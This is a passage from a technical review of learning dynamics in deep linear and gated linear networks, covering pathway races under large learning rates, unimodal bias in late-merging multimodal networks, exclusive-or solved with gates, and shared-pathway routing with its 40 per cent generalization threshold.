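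Kim and Lee proved that the gap shrinks in this way near the equal division, provided that the sharpness stays close to 2/η, a condition they took from earlier theory. They did not prove that a network in which one pathway has won will always get close enough to the equal division for the theorem to apply, but their simulations support this claim.

One of their formulas has the wrong exponent. They write that the ratio of two whole pathways' growth rates equals the ratio of their strengths raised to the power D − 1. That exponent applies to the weights of single layers, for which da₁/da₂ = (a₁/a₂)^(D−1). For whole pathways the exponent is 2 − 2/D, which never exceeds 2. With twenty matrices, a pathway that is 10 per cent stronger than another grows 1.2 times as fast, whereas an exponent of 19 would give 6.1 times. The sharpness theorem does not use this formula, so the error does not affect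 it.

### How far the redistribution goes

Large steps also weaken the advantage of a shallower pathway but do not remove it. For pathways of three and seven matrices and a mode of strength 1, the flattest solution gives 0.81 of the strength to the shallower pathway and 0.19 to the deeper one. Kim and Lee trained pairs of pathways with three, five and seven matrices each, at the largest learning rate for which the flattest solution is stable, and the networks approached the predicted divisions.

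They explain this by saying that a shallow pathway alone is a sharper solution than a deep one alone. But their own formula gives the reverse for a mode of strength 1, where the sharpness is 3 for the shallow pathway of three matrices and 7 for the deep pathway of seven. The shallow pathway is sharper only for modes weaker than about 0.11. Redistribution is possible because the best division between the pathways has a sharpness of 2.67, which is lower than that of either pathway alone. This is only slightly lower than the shallow pathway's sharpness, so redistribution happens only at learning rates between about 0.67 and 0.75.

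In a task with several modes, the same learning rate applies to all of them. Weaker modes have lower sharpness, so a rate high enough to redistribute the strongest mode across pathways may leave each of the others in the pathway that won the race to learn it. In the four-item task with two pathways of three matrices, redistribution of the shared mode starts at a learning rate of about 0.18. Redistribution of the mode that separates animals from plants would start at 0.32, but above 0.23 the shared mode is unstable even when it is divided equally between the pathways.

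A step can also be so large that the leading pathway's weight jumps past zero and changes sign, after which the analysis no longer applies. For a single chain, Kim and Lee calculated the largest learning rate at which this cannot happen after any first overshoot. This rate multiplied by the sharpness of the single-pathway solution is 3.7 for three matrices and 5.8 for twenty, and the product grows roughly with the logarithm of depth. Two pathways of twenty matrices need a product of only 3.7 to share equally, but ten such pathways would need about 16, far above the guaranteed safe limit of 5.8. Kim and Lee suggest that this may be one reason why it helps to start with a small learning rate and raise it later, a common practice called warm-up, but they did not test the suggestion.

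Their test on a nonlinear network used two pathways, each with three matrices and tanh units. At a learning rate of about 0.33, one pathway learned the strongest mode, and at about 0.84 the two shared it almost equally. Other runs suggested that tanh networks need slightly higher learning rates than linear ones to reach an equal division. The result agrees with the linear theory on a small network, but it does not show how often ordinary training, with many modes and noisy gradients, uses learning rates that lead to an equal division.

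## Two kinds of input joined at different depths

A network that recognises emotions in video clips has to combine two inputs, the picture and the sound. Both can enter the same first layer, or each can go through its own branch, with the branches joining later. Unlike pathways that share one input, these branches carry different information, and the network may need both. Even so, networks with branches that join late often learn to use one input long before the other.

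Zhang, Latham and Saxe (2024), in *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks*, explained this for linear networks and calculated how long the delay lasts. They call the inputs modalities and call the period when the network uses only one of them the unimodal phase.

In the multimodal linear network, inputs A and B each pass through F weight matrices of their own. The network adds the results in one layer and passes the sum through the remaining D − F matrices, which both inputs share. The inputs merge in the first hidden layer when F = 1 (early merging) and only at the output when F = D (late merging). The output is a single number, a weighted sum of the components of A and B. The choice of F doesn't affect what the network can compute, as long as no layer is missing.

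### Why late merging creates a saddle

Take two matrices, and let each input be a single number. With late merging and one hidden unit per branch, the output is b₁a₁x_A + b₂a₂x_B. The weights for input B follow

τ da₂/dt = b₂r and τ db₂/dt = a₂r

where r is the correlation between x_B and the part of the target that the network does not yet produce. Suppose that the network has learned to use A while a₂ and b₂ are still close to zero. Both speeds are then close to zero as well, however large r is. This is a saddle at which the network uses A as well as it can and ignores B. There is another with the inputs swapped.

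With early merging, the output is b(a₁x_A + a₂x_B), and the weight for B follows

τ da₂/dt = br

Both inputs share the weight b, which is already large because the network has learned A. So a₂ starts growing at once, even from exactly zero, and the network has no saddle at which it uses A alone. The only remaining saddles are those where the network's output is zero.

Let the target be x_A + x_B, with uncorrelated inputs of variance 4 and 1. Solving the equations with τ = 1 and a starting strength of 0.001 gives these times (for early merging, the first-layer weights start lined up with the data):

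| | Input A half learned | Input B half learned |
|---|---|---|
| Early merging | 0.84 | 1.28 |
| Late merging | 0.86 | 3.45 |

With early merging, the network still learns one input before the other, but the gap of 0.44 stays the same as the starting weights shrink. With late merging, the gap keeps growing and is 5.2 at a starting strength of one millionth.

### The ratio of the two learning times

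Let s_A be the strength of the correlation between input A and the target. For a single number this is the average of y times x_A, and for a longer input it is the length of the row Σ_yA that holds these averages. Define s_B in the same way, and call the input with the larger strength A. Let r_B be the strength of B's correlation with what remains of the target after the best fit from A alone:

r_B = ‖Σ_yB − Σ_yA Σ_A⁻¹ Σ_AB‖

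Here Σ_A holds the correlations within input A, Σ_AB holds those between the two inputs, and the double bars mean length. The formula that Zhang, Latham and Saxe derived for late merging with small starting weights is

t_B / t_A = 1 + (s_A − s_B) / r_B

During the first plateau, the weights for A grow exponentially at the rate s_A/τ and those for B at s_B/τ. Learning A from weights of size a₀ takes about (τ/s_A) ln(1/a₀). By then the weights for B have gone through only a fraction s_B/s_A of the doublings they need. They complete the rest at the new rate r_B/τ, which takes (τ/r_B)(1 − s_B/s_A) ln(1/a₀). Dividing the total time for B by the time for A cancels the logarithm, so the ratio does not depend on the starting size.

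In the example, s_A = 4, s_B = 1 and r_B = 1, which gives a ratio of 4. Correlation between the inputs changes all three numbers:

| Correlation of A and B | s_A | s_B | r_B | t_B / t_A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 0.75 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 5.8 | 2.8 | 0.19 | 16.8 |

At a correlation of 0.9, input A predicts most of what B contributes, so little error remains to drive the learning of B. Until the network learns B, it multiplies x_A by 1.45 instead of the correct value of 1. If s_A and s_B are equal, however, the ratio is 1 and the network learns both inputs together, even with late merging.

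### Moving the merging layer deeper

In deeper networks, a saddle that uses one input alone exists whenever each branch has at least two matrices of its own. Once the network has learned A, the common matrices have already grown. Input B then only has to grow its own F matrices, so the single-input phase has the same form as the plateau of a single chain with F matrices. If the weights that carry A end up near 1 and τ = 1, the plateau formulas for a single chain give its length, with F in place of D and K = (s_A − s_B)/(s_A r_B) in place of 1/s. For the uncorrelated example K is 0.75, and a network with four matrices in total has single-input phases of roughly these lengths:

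| Matrices before merging | Starting weights of 0.1 | Starting weights of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No plateau | No plateau |
| 2 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 75 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 3,750 |

The total depth mostly affects the first plateau. With starting weights of 0.01, learning A takes about 1,100 to 1,250 units of time wherever the branches merge. Merging after three matrices therefore adds only about 6 per cent to the training time, while merging at the output quadruples it. For fully late merging, the ratio matches the two-matrix formula at any depth.

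### Learning the less useful input first

The network first learns the input with the larger s, but s depends on the input's scale as well as on how much it helps predict the output. A scalar input with variance v, used alone, reduces the squared error by s²/v.

Suppose that the target is x_A + 6x_B, where the inputs are uncorrelated, x_A has variance 4 and x_B has variance 0.25. Then s_A = 4 and s_B = 1.5, so a late-merging network learns A first, and B takes 2.67 times as long. But learning A removes only 4 of the total error of 13, while learning B removes 9. Stopping training during the single-input phase therefore leaves an error of 9, whereas a network trained only on B would have reached 4. When a network first learns the input that reduces the error less, Zhang, Latham and Saxe call it superficial modality preference. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization*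 (Fernando, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reproduced it in a toy network with two matrices.

Changing an input's units can reverse the order in which the network learns the inputs. Multiplying x_B by 4 before training lowers its useful weight to 1.5 and raises its variance to 4, so s_B rises to 6 and the network learns B first. Whitening each input separately avoids this problem in the linear theory, because the error that each input removes alone then equals s².

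### When the network never learns the second input

With enough training data, r_B stays above zero and the single-input phase eventually ends. Early and late merging then lead to the same weighted sum, and a long single-input phase does harm only if training stops too soon.

With little data, the phase can last forever. Suppose the target is again x_A + x_B, but the only training example has x_A = 2, x_B = 1 and y = 3. A late-merging network with tiny starting weights learns to output 1.5x_A. This fits the example exactly, so r_B is zero and nothing drives the learning of B. An early-merging network learns 1.2x_A + 0.6x_B, which also fits exactly. On new data where both inputs vary independently with variance 1, the average squared error is 1.25 for the late-merging network and 0.20 for the early-merging one, compared with 2 for always outputting zero.

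The same thing can happen when input A contains at least as many numbers as there are training examples, because a linear map from A can usually fit every target, including the parts that come from B. Zhang, Latham and Saxe call this a permanent unimodal bias. It makes predictions on new data worse, and longer training does not help because there is no training error left to learn from.

### Tests on sound and pictures

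Zhang, Latham and Saxe found that their results extend to nonlinear networks in certain settings. The easiest to understand is a ReLU network with two layers of weights learning a linear task from inputs that are symmetric around zero. Each ReLU unit responds to only half the examples, which halves the early growth rates for both inputs but leaves their ratio unchanged.

Practical networks for sound and video are much further from the theory. They have many nonlinear layers, start from larger weights and usually learn to choose among categories. Fernando and colleagues trained such networks, all with late merging, on several datasets. One was CREMA-D, in which actors express six emotions:

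| Accuracy on CREMA-D, % | Both inputs | Sound branch | Picture branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | – | 59.3 | – |
| Pictures only | – | – | 61.0 |
| Ordinary joint training | 60.3 | 58.0 | 22.7 |
| Joint training plus equal weight on each branch | 65.5 | 58.8 | 59.7 |
| Priority to the branch that lags behind | 76.0 | 55.6 | 59.8 |

After ordinary joint training, the picture branch was little better than a random guess among six emotions, which is right about 17 per cent of the time. The network had mostly learned from the sound, although pictures alone do at least as well as sound alone. Compared with the network trained with priority to the lagging branch, it had a lower error on the training data but a higher error on new clips. These results resemble a single-input phase that lasted until training stopped.

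The method in the last row gives each branch its own output, measures how far each branch's error is from the lowest it could reach, and adds the larger gap to the training objective. It raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points on two other video datasets, but by only 1.4 points on a humour dataset with text, sound and gestures. Fernando and colleagues suggest that this dataset may have little imbalance to correct.

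These results are good evidence that one input can crowd out another in practice, but weaker evidence that the saddle is the cause. Equal weighting produced two branches that each performed well, yet their combined accuracy was more than 10 points below that of the best method, so neglect of one branch can't be the whole problem. To test the theory's main prediction, an experiment would have to vary the layer where the inputs merge and measure when each input begins to contribute.

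*Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) reports a more extreme failure, using three artificial modalities made from ImageNet photographs. In one test, the strongest modality had access to 99 per cent of the data and the other two had access to 1 per cent each. A network trained on the strongest modality alone reached 74.4 per cent accuracy. In a late-merging network, the branch for that modality reached 2.6 per cent, and the two weak branches reached 6.7 and 6.4 per cent.

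The linear theory doesn't account for this, because it predicts that at least the strongest input gets learned. The paper's proposed explanation is that the combined network reached zero training error before any branch had extracted useful features. As in the single-example calculation above, learning stops as soon as the training error is gone, whatever the network has learned by then. When the modalities were less unequal, the branches with more data did better, as one would expect.

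### Limits of early merging

Merging the inputs earlier might avoid the problems of late merging. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) compared the two designs in models trained from scratch on text and images. Early merging gave a lower final error in small models, but the two designs converged as the models grew. Their errors fell with computation at almost identical rates, with exponents of −0.0492 for early merging and −0.0494 for late. Early merging also trained faster and used less memory. However, these errors were measured at the end of training, so they might not reflect a long phase midway through when the model used only one input.

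Early merging can also hurt learning when the two inputs need different kinds of processing. Zhang, Latham and Saxe trained two-layer ReLU networks to add a number from one input to the exclusive-or of two bits (whether they differ) from the other. Networks with late merging learned the task reliably, but those with early merging could fail when the number varied a lot, presumably because the strong linear signal dominated hidden units that the network also needed for the exclusive-or.

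## Exclusive-or solved by a linear network with gates

Exclusive-or, the harder half of the task in the last experiment, is also the smallest task that no linear network can solve. Write the two bits as +1 or −1. The target is 1 if they differ and −1 if they are equal:

| First bit | Second bit | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 |

Flipping the signs of both bits flips the sign of a linear network's output, but (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the same target. Multiplying each input by its target and adding up the results gives (0, 0), so the input-output correlation matrix is zero and the task has no modes. A linear network of any depth can do no better than output zero for every example.

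In their 2022 paper on the neural race, Saxe and colleagues solved exclusive-or by adding gates to a linear network. The gates leave the equations for each part of the network almost unchanged.

### Gates on layers and connections

A gated deep linear network has an architecture graph, which can branch and merge. Each node of the graph is a layer of units, and each edge is a weight matrix from one layer to another. Every node and every edge has a gate, whose value can differ from one example to the next. The activity of layer v is

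h_v = g_v × Σ_q g_q W_q h_source(q)

The sum runs over all edges q into layer v, and source(q) is the layer where edge q starts. The node gate g_v switches the whole layer on or off, while the edge gate g_q switches only edge q.

Following the activity from input to output gives one term for each pathway:

output = Σ_p g_p W_p x

Here W_p is the product of the weight matrices along pathway p, and g_p is the product of all its gates, so one closed gate closes the pathway. For any single example, the gates are fixed numbers, so the output is a linear function of the input. The network can still compute a nonlinear function because different examples can use different pathways.

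Saxe and colleagues suggest that a gate can represent context, such as which of two tasks is current, or stand in for a ReLU unit. A ReLU unit with weights w outputs max(0, w·x), which equals w·x multiplied by a gate that is 1 when w·x is positive and 0 otherwise. This gate can change during training because it depends on the unit's weights. But in the gated linear network, the theorist sets every gate for every example before training starts, and gradient descent changes only the weights.

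### A separate dataset for each pathway

On one example, the error is y − Σ_j g_j W_j x, where j runs over the pathways to that output. Training minimizes half its squared length, averaged over the examples. To find how the weights on one edge e change, we only need the pathways that pass through e. For each of them, W_p = L_p W_e F_p, where F_p is the product of the matrices before e and L_p is the product of those after it. The chain rule then gives a contribution of

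L_pᵀ × g_p × (error) × xᵀ × F_pᵀ

L_p and F_p are the same for every example, so the averaging affects only what stands between them. The result is

τ dW_e/dt = Σ_p L_pᵀ [ Σyx(p) − Σ_j W_j Σx(j, p) ] F_pᵀ

where

Σyx(p) = average of g_p y xᵀ

Σx(j, p) = average of g_j g_p x xᵀ

(If pathways j and p start from different input layers, the second average uses the input of j for the first x and the input of p for the other.)

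The bracket has the same form as in an ordinary linear network, and the gates appear only inside the correlation matrices. If every gate is 0 or 1, Σyx(p) includes only the examples on which pathway p is open, so each pathway learns like a linear network with its own dataset. Σx(j, p) includes only the examples on which pathways j and p are both open. If two pathways are never open together, this matrix is zero, so neither can reduce the other's error, although they can still affect each other through shared weights.

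A network with N pathways has up to N input-output correlation matrices and N² input correlation matrices. Gradient flow depends on the data only through these matrices.

Gates change the modes of the four-item task. Suppose that one pathway is open for the canary and the salmon, and a separate one for the oak and the rose. Each pathway then has two modes, whose strengths are calculated from sums over examples, as before. One is what its two items have in common, with a strength of √5 (about 2.24), and the other is the difference between them, with a strength of 1. No mode separates animals from plants, because the gates already do that. From a starting strength of 0.001, each pathway has half learned its items' common properties at time 1.72. The ungated network predicts for a while that a salmon has roots, but the gated network never does.

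### One equation for each connection

These equations still mix the modes, as they did in the single chain. Saxe and colleagues separate them under two conditions.

The modes never mix if two conditions hold at the start. The first is that the correlation matrices share their singular vectors. Every pathway from a given input layer must use the same set of input patterns, and every pathway to a given output layer must use the same set of output patterns. Only the strengths may differ between pathways. The second condition is that the starting weights are decoupled.

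Each edge then has one number per mode. Let b_e be that number for edge e, and let u_j be the product of these numbers along pathway j. For each mode,

τ db_e/dt = Σ_p (product of the other weights on p) × [ s(p) − Σ_j d(j, p) u_j ]

where s(p) is the mode's strength in pathway p's own dataset, and d(j, p) is the input variance along the mode on the examples that j and p share. A matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights has a million entries but at most 1,000 singular values, so this reduction removes most of the variables. It is exact for gated networks that meet the conditions. The remaining equations have a solution in closed form only in some cases.

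The earlier networks are special cases in which every gate is always open. In a network that merges two inputs early, the weight after the merging layer lies on the pathways of both inputs, so its gradient has a term from each. In general, a weight on many pathways tends to learn faster, which matters for the routing tasks in the next section.

The first condition is restrictive when pathways share weights. Suppose two pathways with separate outputs use the same first layer, and one needs the input pattern (1, 0) while the other needs (1, 1). These patterns are not at right angles, so no single set of modes works for both. Pathways that share no weights and are never open together are effectively separate networks, so each can have its own patterns.

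### Four pathways for four examples

For exclusive-or, Saxe and colleagues use four pathways of two matrices each, and open each pathway on exactly one of the four examples. Take the pathway for the input (1, −1), whose target is 1. It is open a quarter of the time, so

Σyx = ¼ (1, −1)

and its input correlation matrix is

| | First bit | Second bit |
|---|---|---|
| First bit | ¼ | −¼ |
| Second bit | −¼ | ¼ |

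The only mode has the input pattern v = (1, −1)/√2. Its strength is the length of Σyx, s = √2/4, or about 0.354. The input variance along v is d = ½. The other three pathways have the same s and d with different patterns or signs, so solving one pathway solves them all. (The paper's own calculation gives the input (1, 1) a target of 1, which is wrong for exclusive-or but doesn't affect s or d.)

No two pathways are ever open together, so with balanced layers each pathway follows the earlier sigmoid for a mode with input variance d. From a starting strength u₀, its strength u is

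u(t) = (s/d) / [ 1 − (1 − s/(d u₀)) e^(−2st/τ) ]

The strength levels off at s/d = 1/√2, or about 0.707. At that strength, the output for the pathway's example is 0.707 × √2 = 1, which is the correct answer. Adding up the four pathways gives the loss

½ − √2 u + u²

which equals (u − 1/√2)² and falls from ½ to zero. With u₀ = 0.001, each pathway reaches half its final strength at about 9.3τ:

| Time, in units of τ | Strength u | Size of the output (correct: 1) | Loss |
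|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 5 | 0.033 | 0.046 | 0.455 |
| 8 | 0.204 | 0.288 | 0.253 |
| 9.3 | 0.354 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.873 | 0.008 |

Although the task is nonlinear, its learning curve is the same sigmoid as that of a linear network with one hidden layer. Each pathway is open only a quarter of the time, which slows learning but doesn't change the pathway's final strength. Training one pathway on its example alone would multiply both s and d by four, so the pathway would reach half strength sooner, at 2.3τ, and still level off at 0.707.

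All four examples are learned together only because they are equally strong. If the target for one of them were 2 instead of 1, its pathway would be twice as strong and would be half learned at 5.1τ. The loss would fall in two steps.

### Why a ReLU network follows the same curve

Saxe and colleagues compared this solution with ordinary ReLU networks, which have no gates set from outside. They trained a network with 128 hidden units ten times, each time starting from different small random weights. All ten loss curves closely followed the formula. After training, the hidden units fell into four types according to their input weights, matching the four pathways.

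A short calculation shows where the types come from. A ReLU unit with random weights is on for two of the four examples. Suppose its input weights are close to (1, 0), so it is on for (1, 1) and (1, −1), and its output weight is positive. The sum of target times input over those two examples, divided by four, is (0, −½). This pushes the second weight down until the weights reach the direction (1, −1), where the input (1, 1) no longer activates the unit. If the weights go slightly further, the unit turns on for (−1, −1), and the push becomes (½, 0), which moves them back toward (1, −1).

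The unit therefore stays near the direction (1, −1), where the two pushes average to (¼, −¼). This average equals Σyx for the pathway that is open only on (1, −1). The turning barely affects the loss because it happens while the weights are small, as in silent alignment.

In his lecture slides, Saxe lists three assumptions that make the reduction exact for a ReLU network: the chosen gates match the units that are on for each example, each unit stays on for the same examples, and the starting weights are decoupled. Random starting weights violate these assumptions in the exclusive-or runs, so the reduction is approximate there, although the agreement is close. Saxe adds that small random weights do not always give a good approximation.

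Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024), in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?*, found the same agreement on a similar task. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer on four points arranged as in exclusive-or, and trained four linear networks on one point each. The ReLU network's loss dropped several times, and the timing and size of the drops matched the losses of the four linear networks. This adds useful evidence because the drops came at different times, so the linear networks had to match more than a single sigmoid. They also point out that the 2022 paper did not extend the connection between ReLU and gated linear networks beyond exclusive-or.

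### The same input in two contexts

The second small task of Saxe and colleagues has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The target is x₁ in the first context and x₂ in the second, and the two contexts are equally common.

A pathway that is always open cannot distinguish between the contexts. Its correlation matrices are

Σyx = (1/6, 1/6) and Σx = ⅓ × identity

so training leads to the weights (½, ½), the average of the two correct answers. The mean squared error falls from 1/3 to 1/6 and stays there. Adding the context as a further input would not help. A linear network could only use it to add a constant to the output in each context, and the best constant is zero.

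Now open one pathway in the first context and another in the second. Their input-output correlation matrices are

Σyx(1) = (1/6, 0) and Σyx(2) = (0, 1/6)

Each pathway has the input correlation matrix (1/6) × identity, and the matrix linking the two is zero. The first pathway learns the weights (1, 0) and the second learns (0, 1), which solves the task exactly.

The exact solution takes longer to learn than the compromise. The always-open pathway has a strength of √2/6, or about 0.236, and each context's pathway has a strength of 0.167. With two matrices per pathway and a starting strength of 0.001, the compromise is half learned at 13.9τ and the exact solution at 20.7τ. A network with all three pathways would therefore learn the compromise first.

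*Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch, Juechems et al., 2022) studied a related problem in ReLU networks, people and monkeys. The networks received images of blobs and a context signal, and had to report the horizontal position in one context and the vertical position in the other. When training started from small weights, the hidden layer mostly represented the relevant position in each context and suppressed the other. This resembles the gated solution, where the pathway for the first context ends up ignoring x₂. Networks that started from large weights learned up to ten times faster, but they kept both positions in the hidden layer and were less robust to noisy inputs.

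Flesch and colleagues also had 32 people sort pictures of trees by branch density in one context and leaf density in the other. Accuracy rose from 64 to 88 per cent with training. The average error in the angle of people's category boundaries fell from 27 to 7 degrees, whereas the compromise solution would be off by 45 degrees. Brain scans showed the same suppression of the irrelevant feature in parts of the frontal and parietal cortex. In recordings from two macaques on a similar task, one animal's neural activity clearly fitted this pattern, but the other's mostly reflected a single feature in both contexts.

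Saxe and colleagues cite these results as evidence that brains use this type of solution. The results support the idea that brains suppress irrelevant features, but they are weaker evidence for separate gated pathways, since other mechanisms could produce the same suppression.

### Different gates, different predictions

Exclusive-or is itself a task with two contexts. When the first bit is 1, the target is minus the second bit, and when the first bit is −1, the target equals the second bit. Two pathways are therefore enough, one for each value of the first bit. Solving the equations for three choices of gates, with u₀ = 0.001, gives:

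| When each pathway is open | Pathways | s | d | Half learned at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 0 | 1 | Never |
| For one value of the first bit | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.9τ |
| For one example | 4 | 0.354 | 0.5 | 9.3τ |

The two-pathway network learns faster than the four-pathway one, so its pathways would win a race if one network contained both kinds. But the two-pathway network would be a poor model of the ReLU networks above, because the hidden activity of an open pathway has to change sign with the second bit, and a ReLU unit's activity is never negative. The four-pathway gates give the right curve because they match what ReLU units can do on this task. The equations alone do not determine which gates to use.

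The gates must also be defined for new inputs. The four-pathway network has no defined output for the input (1, 0.5) until someone specifies which pathways that input opens. The two-pathway gates extend naturally to this input because its first bit is still 1, and the trained network would output −0.5.

In later work, *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) infers the gates from a ReLU network. *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) trains the gates by gradient descent along with the weights.

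## Routing many inputs to many outputs: the race between shared and separate pathways

The four pathways for exclusive-or share no weights, so learning in one cannot help another. The central example in the 2022 paper by Saxe and colleagues is a routing task in which many pathways run through the same hidden matrix. They used it to argue that gradient descent favours shared pathways over separate ones, and that sharing lets a network answer correctly for combinations of input and output it was never trained on.

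### Forty-nine routes through one hidden matrix

The network has M input layers and M output layers, called domains. For instance, someone might name an item in any of M languages and want its properties listed in any of M languages. On each example, one input domain presents an item and one output domain has to produce its properties. Gates close all the other domains.

Each input domain has its own weight matrix into the first hidden layer, and each output domain has its own matrix out of the second. A single hidden matrix, which is always open, connects the two hidden layers. A route is a pathway from one input domain to one output domain, so there are M² routes. An item's correct properties are the same on every route.

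Training covers only K output domains for each input domain. In the main simulation, M is 7 and K is 4, so the network trains on 28 of its 49 routes. The dataset is the same size as in the earlier task, with four items and seven properties arranged in a hierarchy.

### Counting the routes through each matrix

Each trained route is open on one in every KM examples, so its correlation matrices are those of the basic task divided by KM. No two routes are open on the same example, so the matrices that link different routes are zero.

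Let b₁, b₂ and b₃ be the weights that carry one mode through an input matrix, the hidden matrix and an output matrix. Assume that all the input matrices start with the same b₁ and all the output matrices with the same b₃, which is roughly true of small random weights. In the general equation for gated networks, every trained route through a matrix adds one term to its gradient, and here each term has the factor 1/(KM). An input or output matrix lies on K trained routes, so its terms add up to K/(KM) = 1/M. The hidden matrix lies on all KM, so its terms add up to 1. With b₃ = b₁, this gives

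τ db₁/dt = (1/M) b₁b₂ (s − b₁²b₂d)

τ db₂/dt = b₁² (s − b₁²b₂d)

where s is the mode's strength and d its input variance in the basic task. K has cancelled out, because training on fewer routes means that each of them comes up more often.

Multiplying the first equation by Mb₁ and the second by b₂ makes the right-hand sides equal, so

Mb₁² − b₂²

stays constant during training. If the weights start small, b₂ ends up about √M times as large as b₁. For M = 7 the factor is 2.65. If every weight starts at 0.2, the ratio reaches 2.60 for the strongest mode of the four-item task and 2.56 for the weakest. Saxe and colleagues found the predicted difference between the layers in their simulations, with the closest match for the stronger modes.

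The factor √M reflects the usual balance between layers. If we combine the M input matrices side by side into one large matrix, the mode's total size in that matrix is √M × b₁, which equals b₂.

The conserved quantity also removes one of the two variables, so a single equation per mode describes the whole network. Simulations that started from decoupled weights matched this equation exactly. In ten runs from small random weights, with 64 units in each hidden layer, the error closely followed the equation's prediction.

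### Correct answers on untrained routes

Suppose training covers the routes from input 1 to output 1, from input 2 to output 1 and from input 2 to output 2, but not from input 1 to output 2. If the canary produces the same hidden activity through both inputs, the network can still produce the right output on the untrained route. The weights from input 1 already map the canary to that activity, and the weights to output 2 already map that activity to the canary's properties.

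After training, an item produced the same activity in the simulated network's first hidden layer whichever input domain it came through. The network also produced correct outputs on the 21 untrained routes, which machine learning researchers call zero-shot generalization. The difference between the canary and the salmon in that layer has an abstraction close to 1 across input domains, by the measure of Yang and colleagues.

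Inputs can share a hidden matrix and still produce different hidden activity. Suppose training covers only the routes from input 1 to output 1 and from input 2 to output 2. The second input matrix could produce the hidden activity with its sign reversed, and the second output matrix could reverse it back. Both trained routes would be perfect, but the route from input 1 to output 2 would output every property with the wrong sign. The training error is the same with or without this reversal, so if the network ends up with common activity, the reason must be how it learns.

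Generalization to untrained routes also depends on the gates. Saxe and colleagues describe the solution as a division between "where" and "what", in which the gates determine which domains to connect and the activity carries the item's identity. On an untrained route, the experimenter still opens the correct gates, so only the weights have to generalize. The result does not show that a network could work out an unfamiliar routing for itself.

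### Faster learning through shared weights

The same task also has solutions with less sharing. At one extreme, each of the M² routes has its own pathway. In between, each group of two input domains and two output domains can use one hidden matrix for its four routes. All these arrangements can reach zero training error.

Let P be the number of routes through each hidden matrix, and suppose that training covers all M² routes. Each hidden matrix then connects √P input domains to √P output domains. An input or output matrix in such a group lies on √P routes, and each route is open on one example in M². Counting as before gives

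τ db₁/dt = (√P/M²) b₁b₂ (s − b₁²b₂d)

τ db₂/dt = (P/M²) b₁² (s − b₁²b₂d)

Now √P × b₁² − b₂² is constant, so small weights approach the balanced curve b₂ = P^(1/4) × b₁. While the mode is still weak, putting this into the first equation gives

τ db₁/dt ≈ (P^(3/4)/M²) s b₁²

For M = 10, P can go from 1 to 100, and 100^(3/4) is about 32. At the same b₁, the fully shared network therefore grows about 32 times as fast as one with a separate pathway for every route. If all the layers start with equal weights, the advantage is slightly smaller, because the hidden matrix first has to grow to its balanced size. The last column below gives the length of the plateau for a mode of strength 1 when every weight starts at 0.1:

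| Routes per hidden matrix, P | Rate of outer weights, √P/M² | Rate of hidden weights, P/M² | Growth at the same b₁, relative to P = 1 | Plateau, in units of τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.8 | 393 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 11 | 111 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 32 | 42 |

A network that always trains on a single route has a plateau of 10. Learning all 100 routes therefore takes about four times as long as learning one if the pathways are fully shared, and 100 times as long if they are separate.

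### From separate speeds to a race

These speeds come from separate calculations, each for a network with one arrangement of gates. Saxe and colleagues inferred from them that when a network contains several arrangements, the one with the most sharing wins. They did not derive a solution for the combined network. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* similarly reports that even with two racing pathways, there is no complete formula for the slower one.

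The outcome is easy to calculate, though, when every route has both a separate pathway and access to a fully shared one, with M = 10, decoupled weights and all routes trained. Both kinds of pathway respond to the same shortfall, so the growth of the shared one determines how much the separate ones can grow. The inference is correct in this case: for a mode with s = d = 1 and starting weights of 0.1, each separate pathway grows only from a strength of 0.001 to 0.0011, while the shared pathway learns the rest of the mode.

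In a chain of three matrices, plateau length is inversely proportional to the size of the starting weights, so separate pathways would win if their weights started more than about 24 times as large as those of the shared pathway. The calculation assumes gradient flow, but large steps can move strength from a winning pathway to the others, as happened with identical parallel pathways.

Training on fewer routes weakens the advantage of sharing. A separate pathway is open on one in every KM examples, so it learns faster as K falls, while the shared pathway's speed doesn't change. With M = 10 and equal starting weights, the separate plateau is 24 times as long as the shared one at K = 10, about 10 times as long at K = 4 and 2.4 times as long at K = 1.

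### The 40 per cent threshold

Saxe and colleagues measured how many routes the network must be trained on before it produces correct outputs on the rest. In simulations with M = 10, the error on untrained routes was large when K was small. Once training covered about 40 per cent of the routes, shared representations dominated reliably and the network generalized.

They then used two sets of real images. For the MNIST digits, they made 100 input domains by rearranging the pixels in 100 ways and 100 output domains by rearranging the ten labels, for 10,000 routes. Each input matrix has to undo its own scrambling before the network can use a common representation. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, they made 40 input domains by rotating the images in steps of 4.5 degrees and 40 output domains by rearranging the labels, for 1,600 routes.

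In both cases, the network did about as well on untrained routes as on trained ones when training covered about 40 per cent of the routes. The MNIST test is more convincing, because the gated network for CIFAR-10 received features from the early layers of a nonlinear network already trained on the full dataset, so part of the object recognition was done in advance. Saxe and colleagues also trained versions with leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative values by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. On MNIST with 1,600 routes, those networks needed training on only about 25 per cent of the routes.

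Pathway counting does not explain why the threshold would be 40 per cent. On the balanced curve, a fully shared pathway has an advantage of K√M over a separate one. At 40 per cent coverage, this advantage is about 13 for M = 10 and 400 for M = 100. If it determined the threshold, larger networks should need a much smaller share of the routes.

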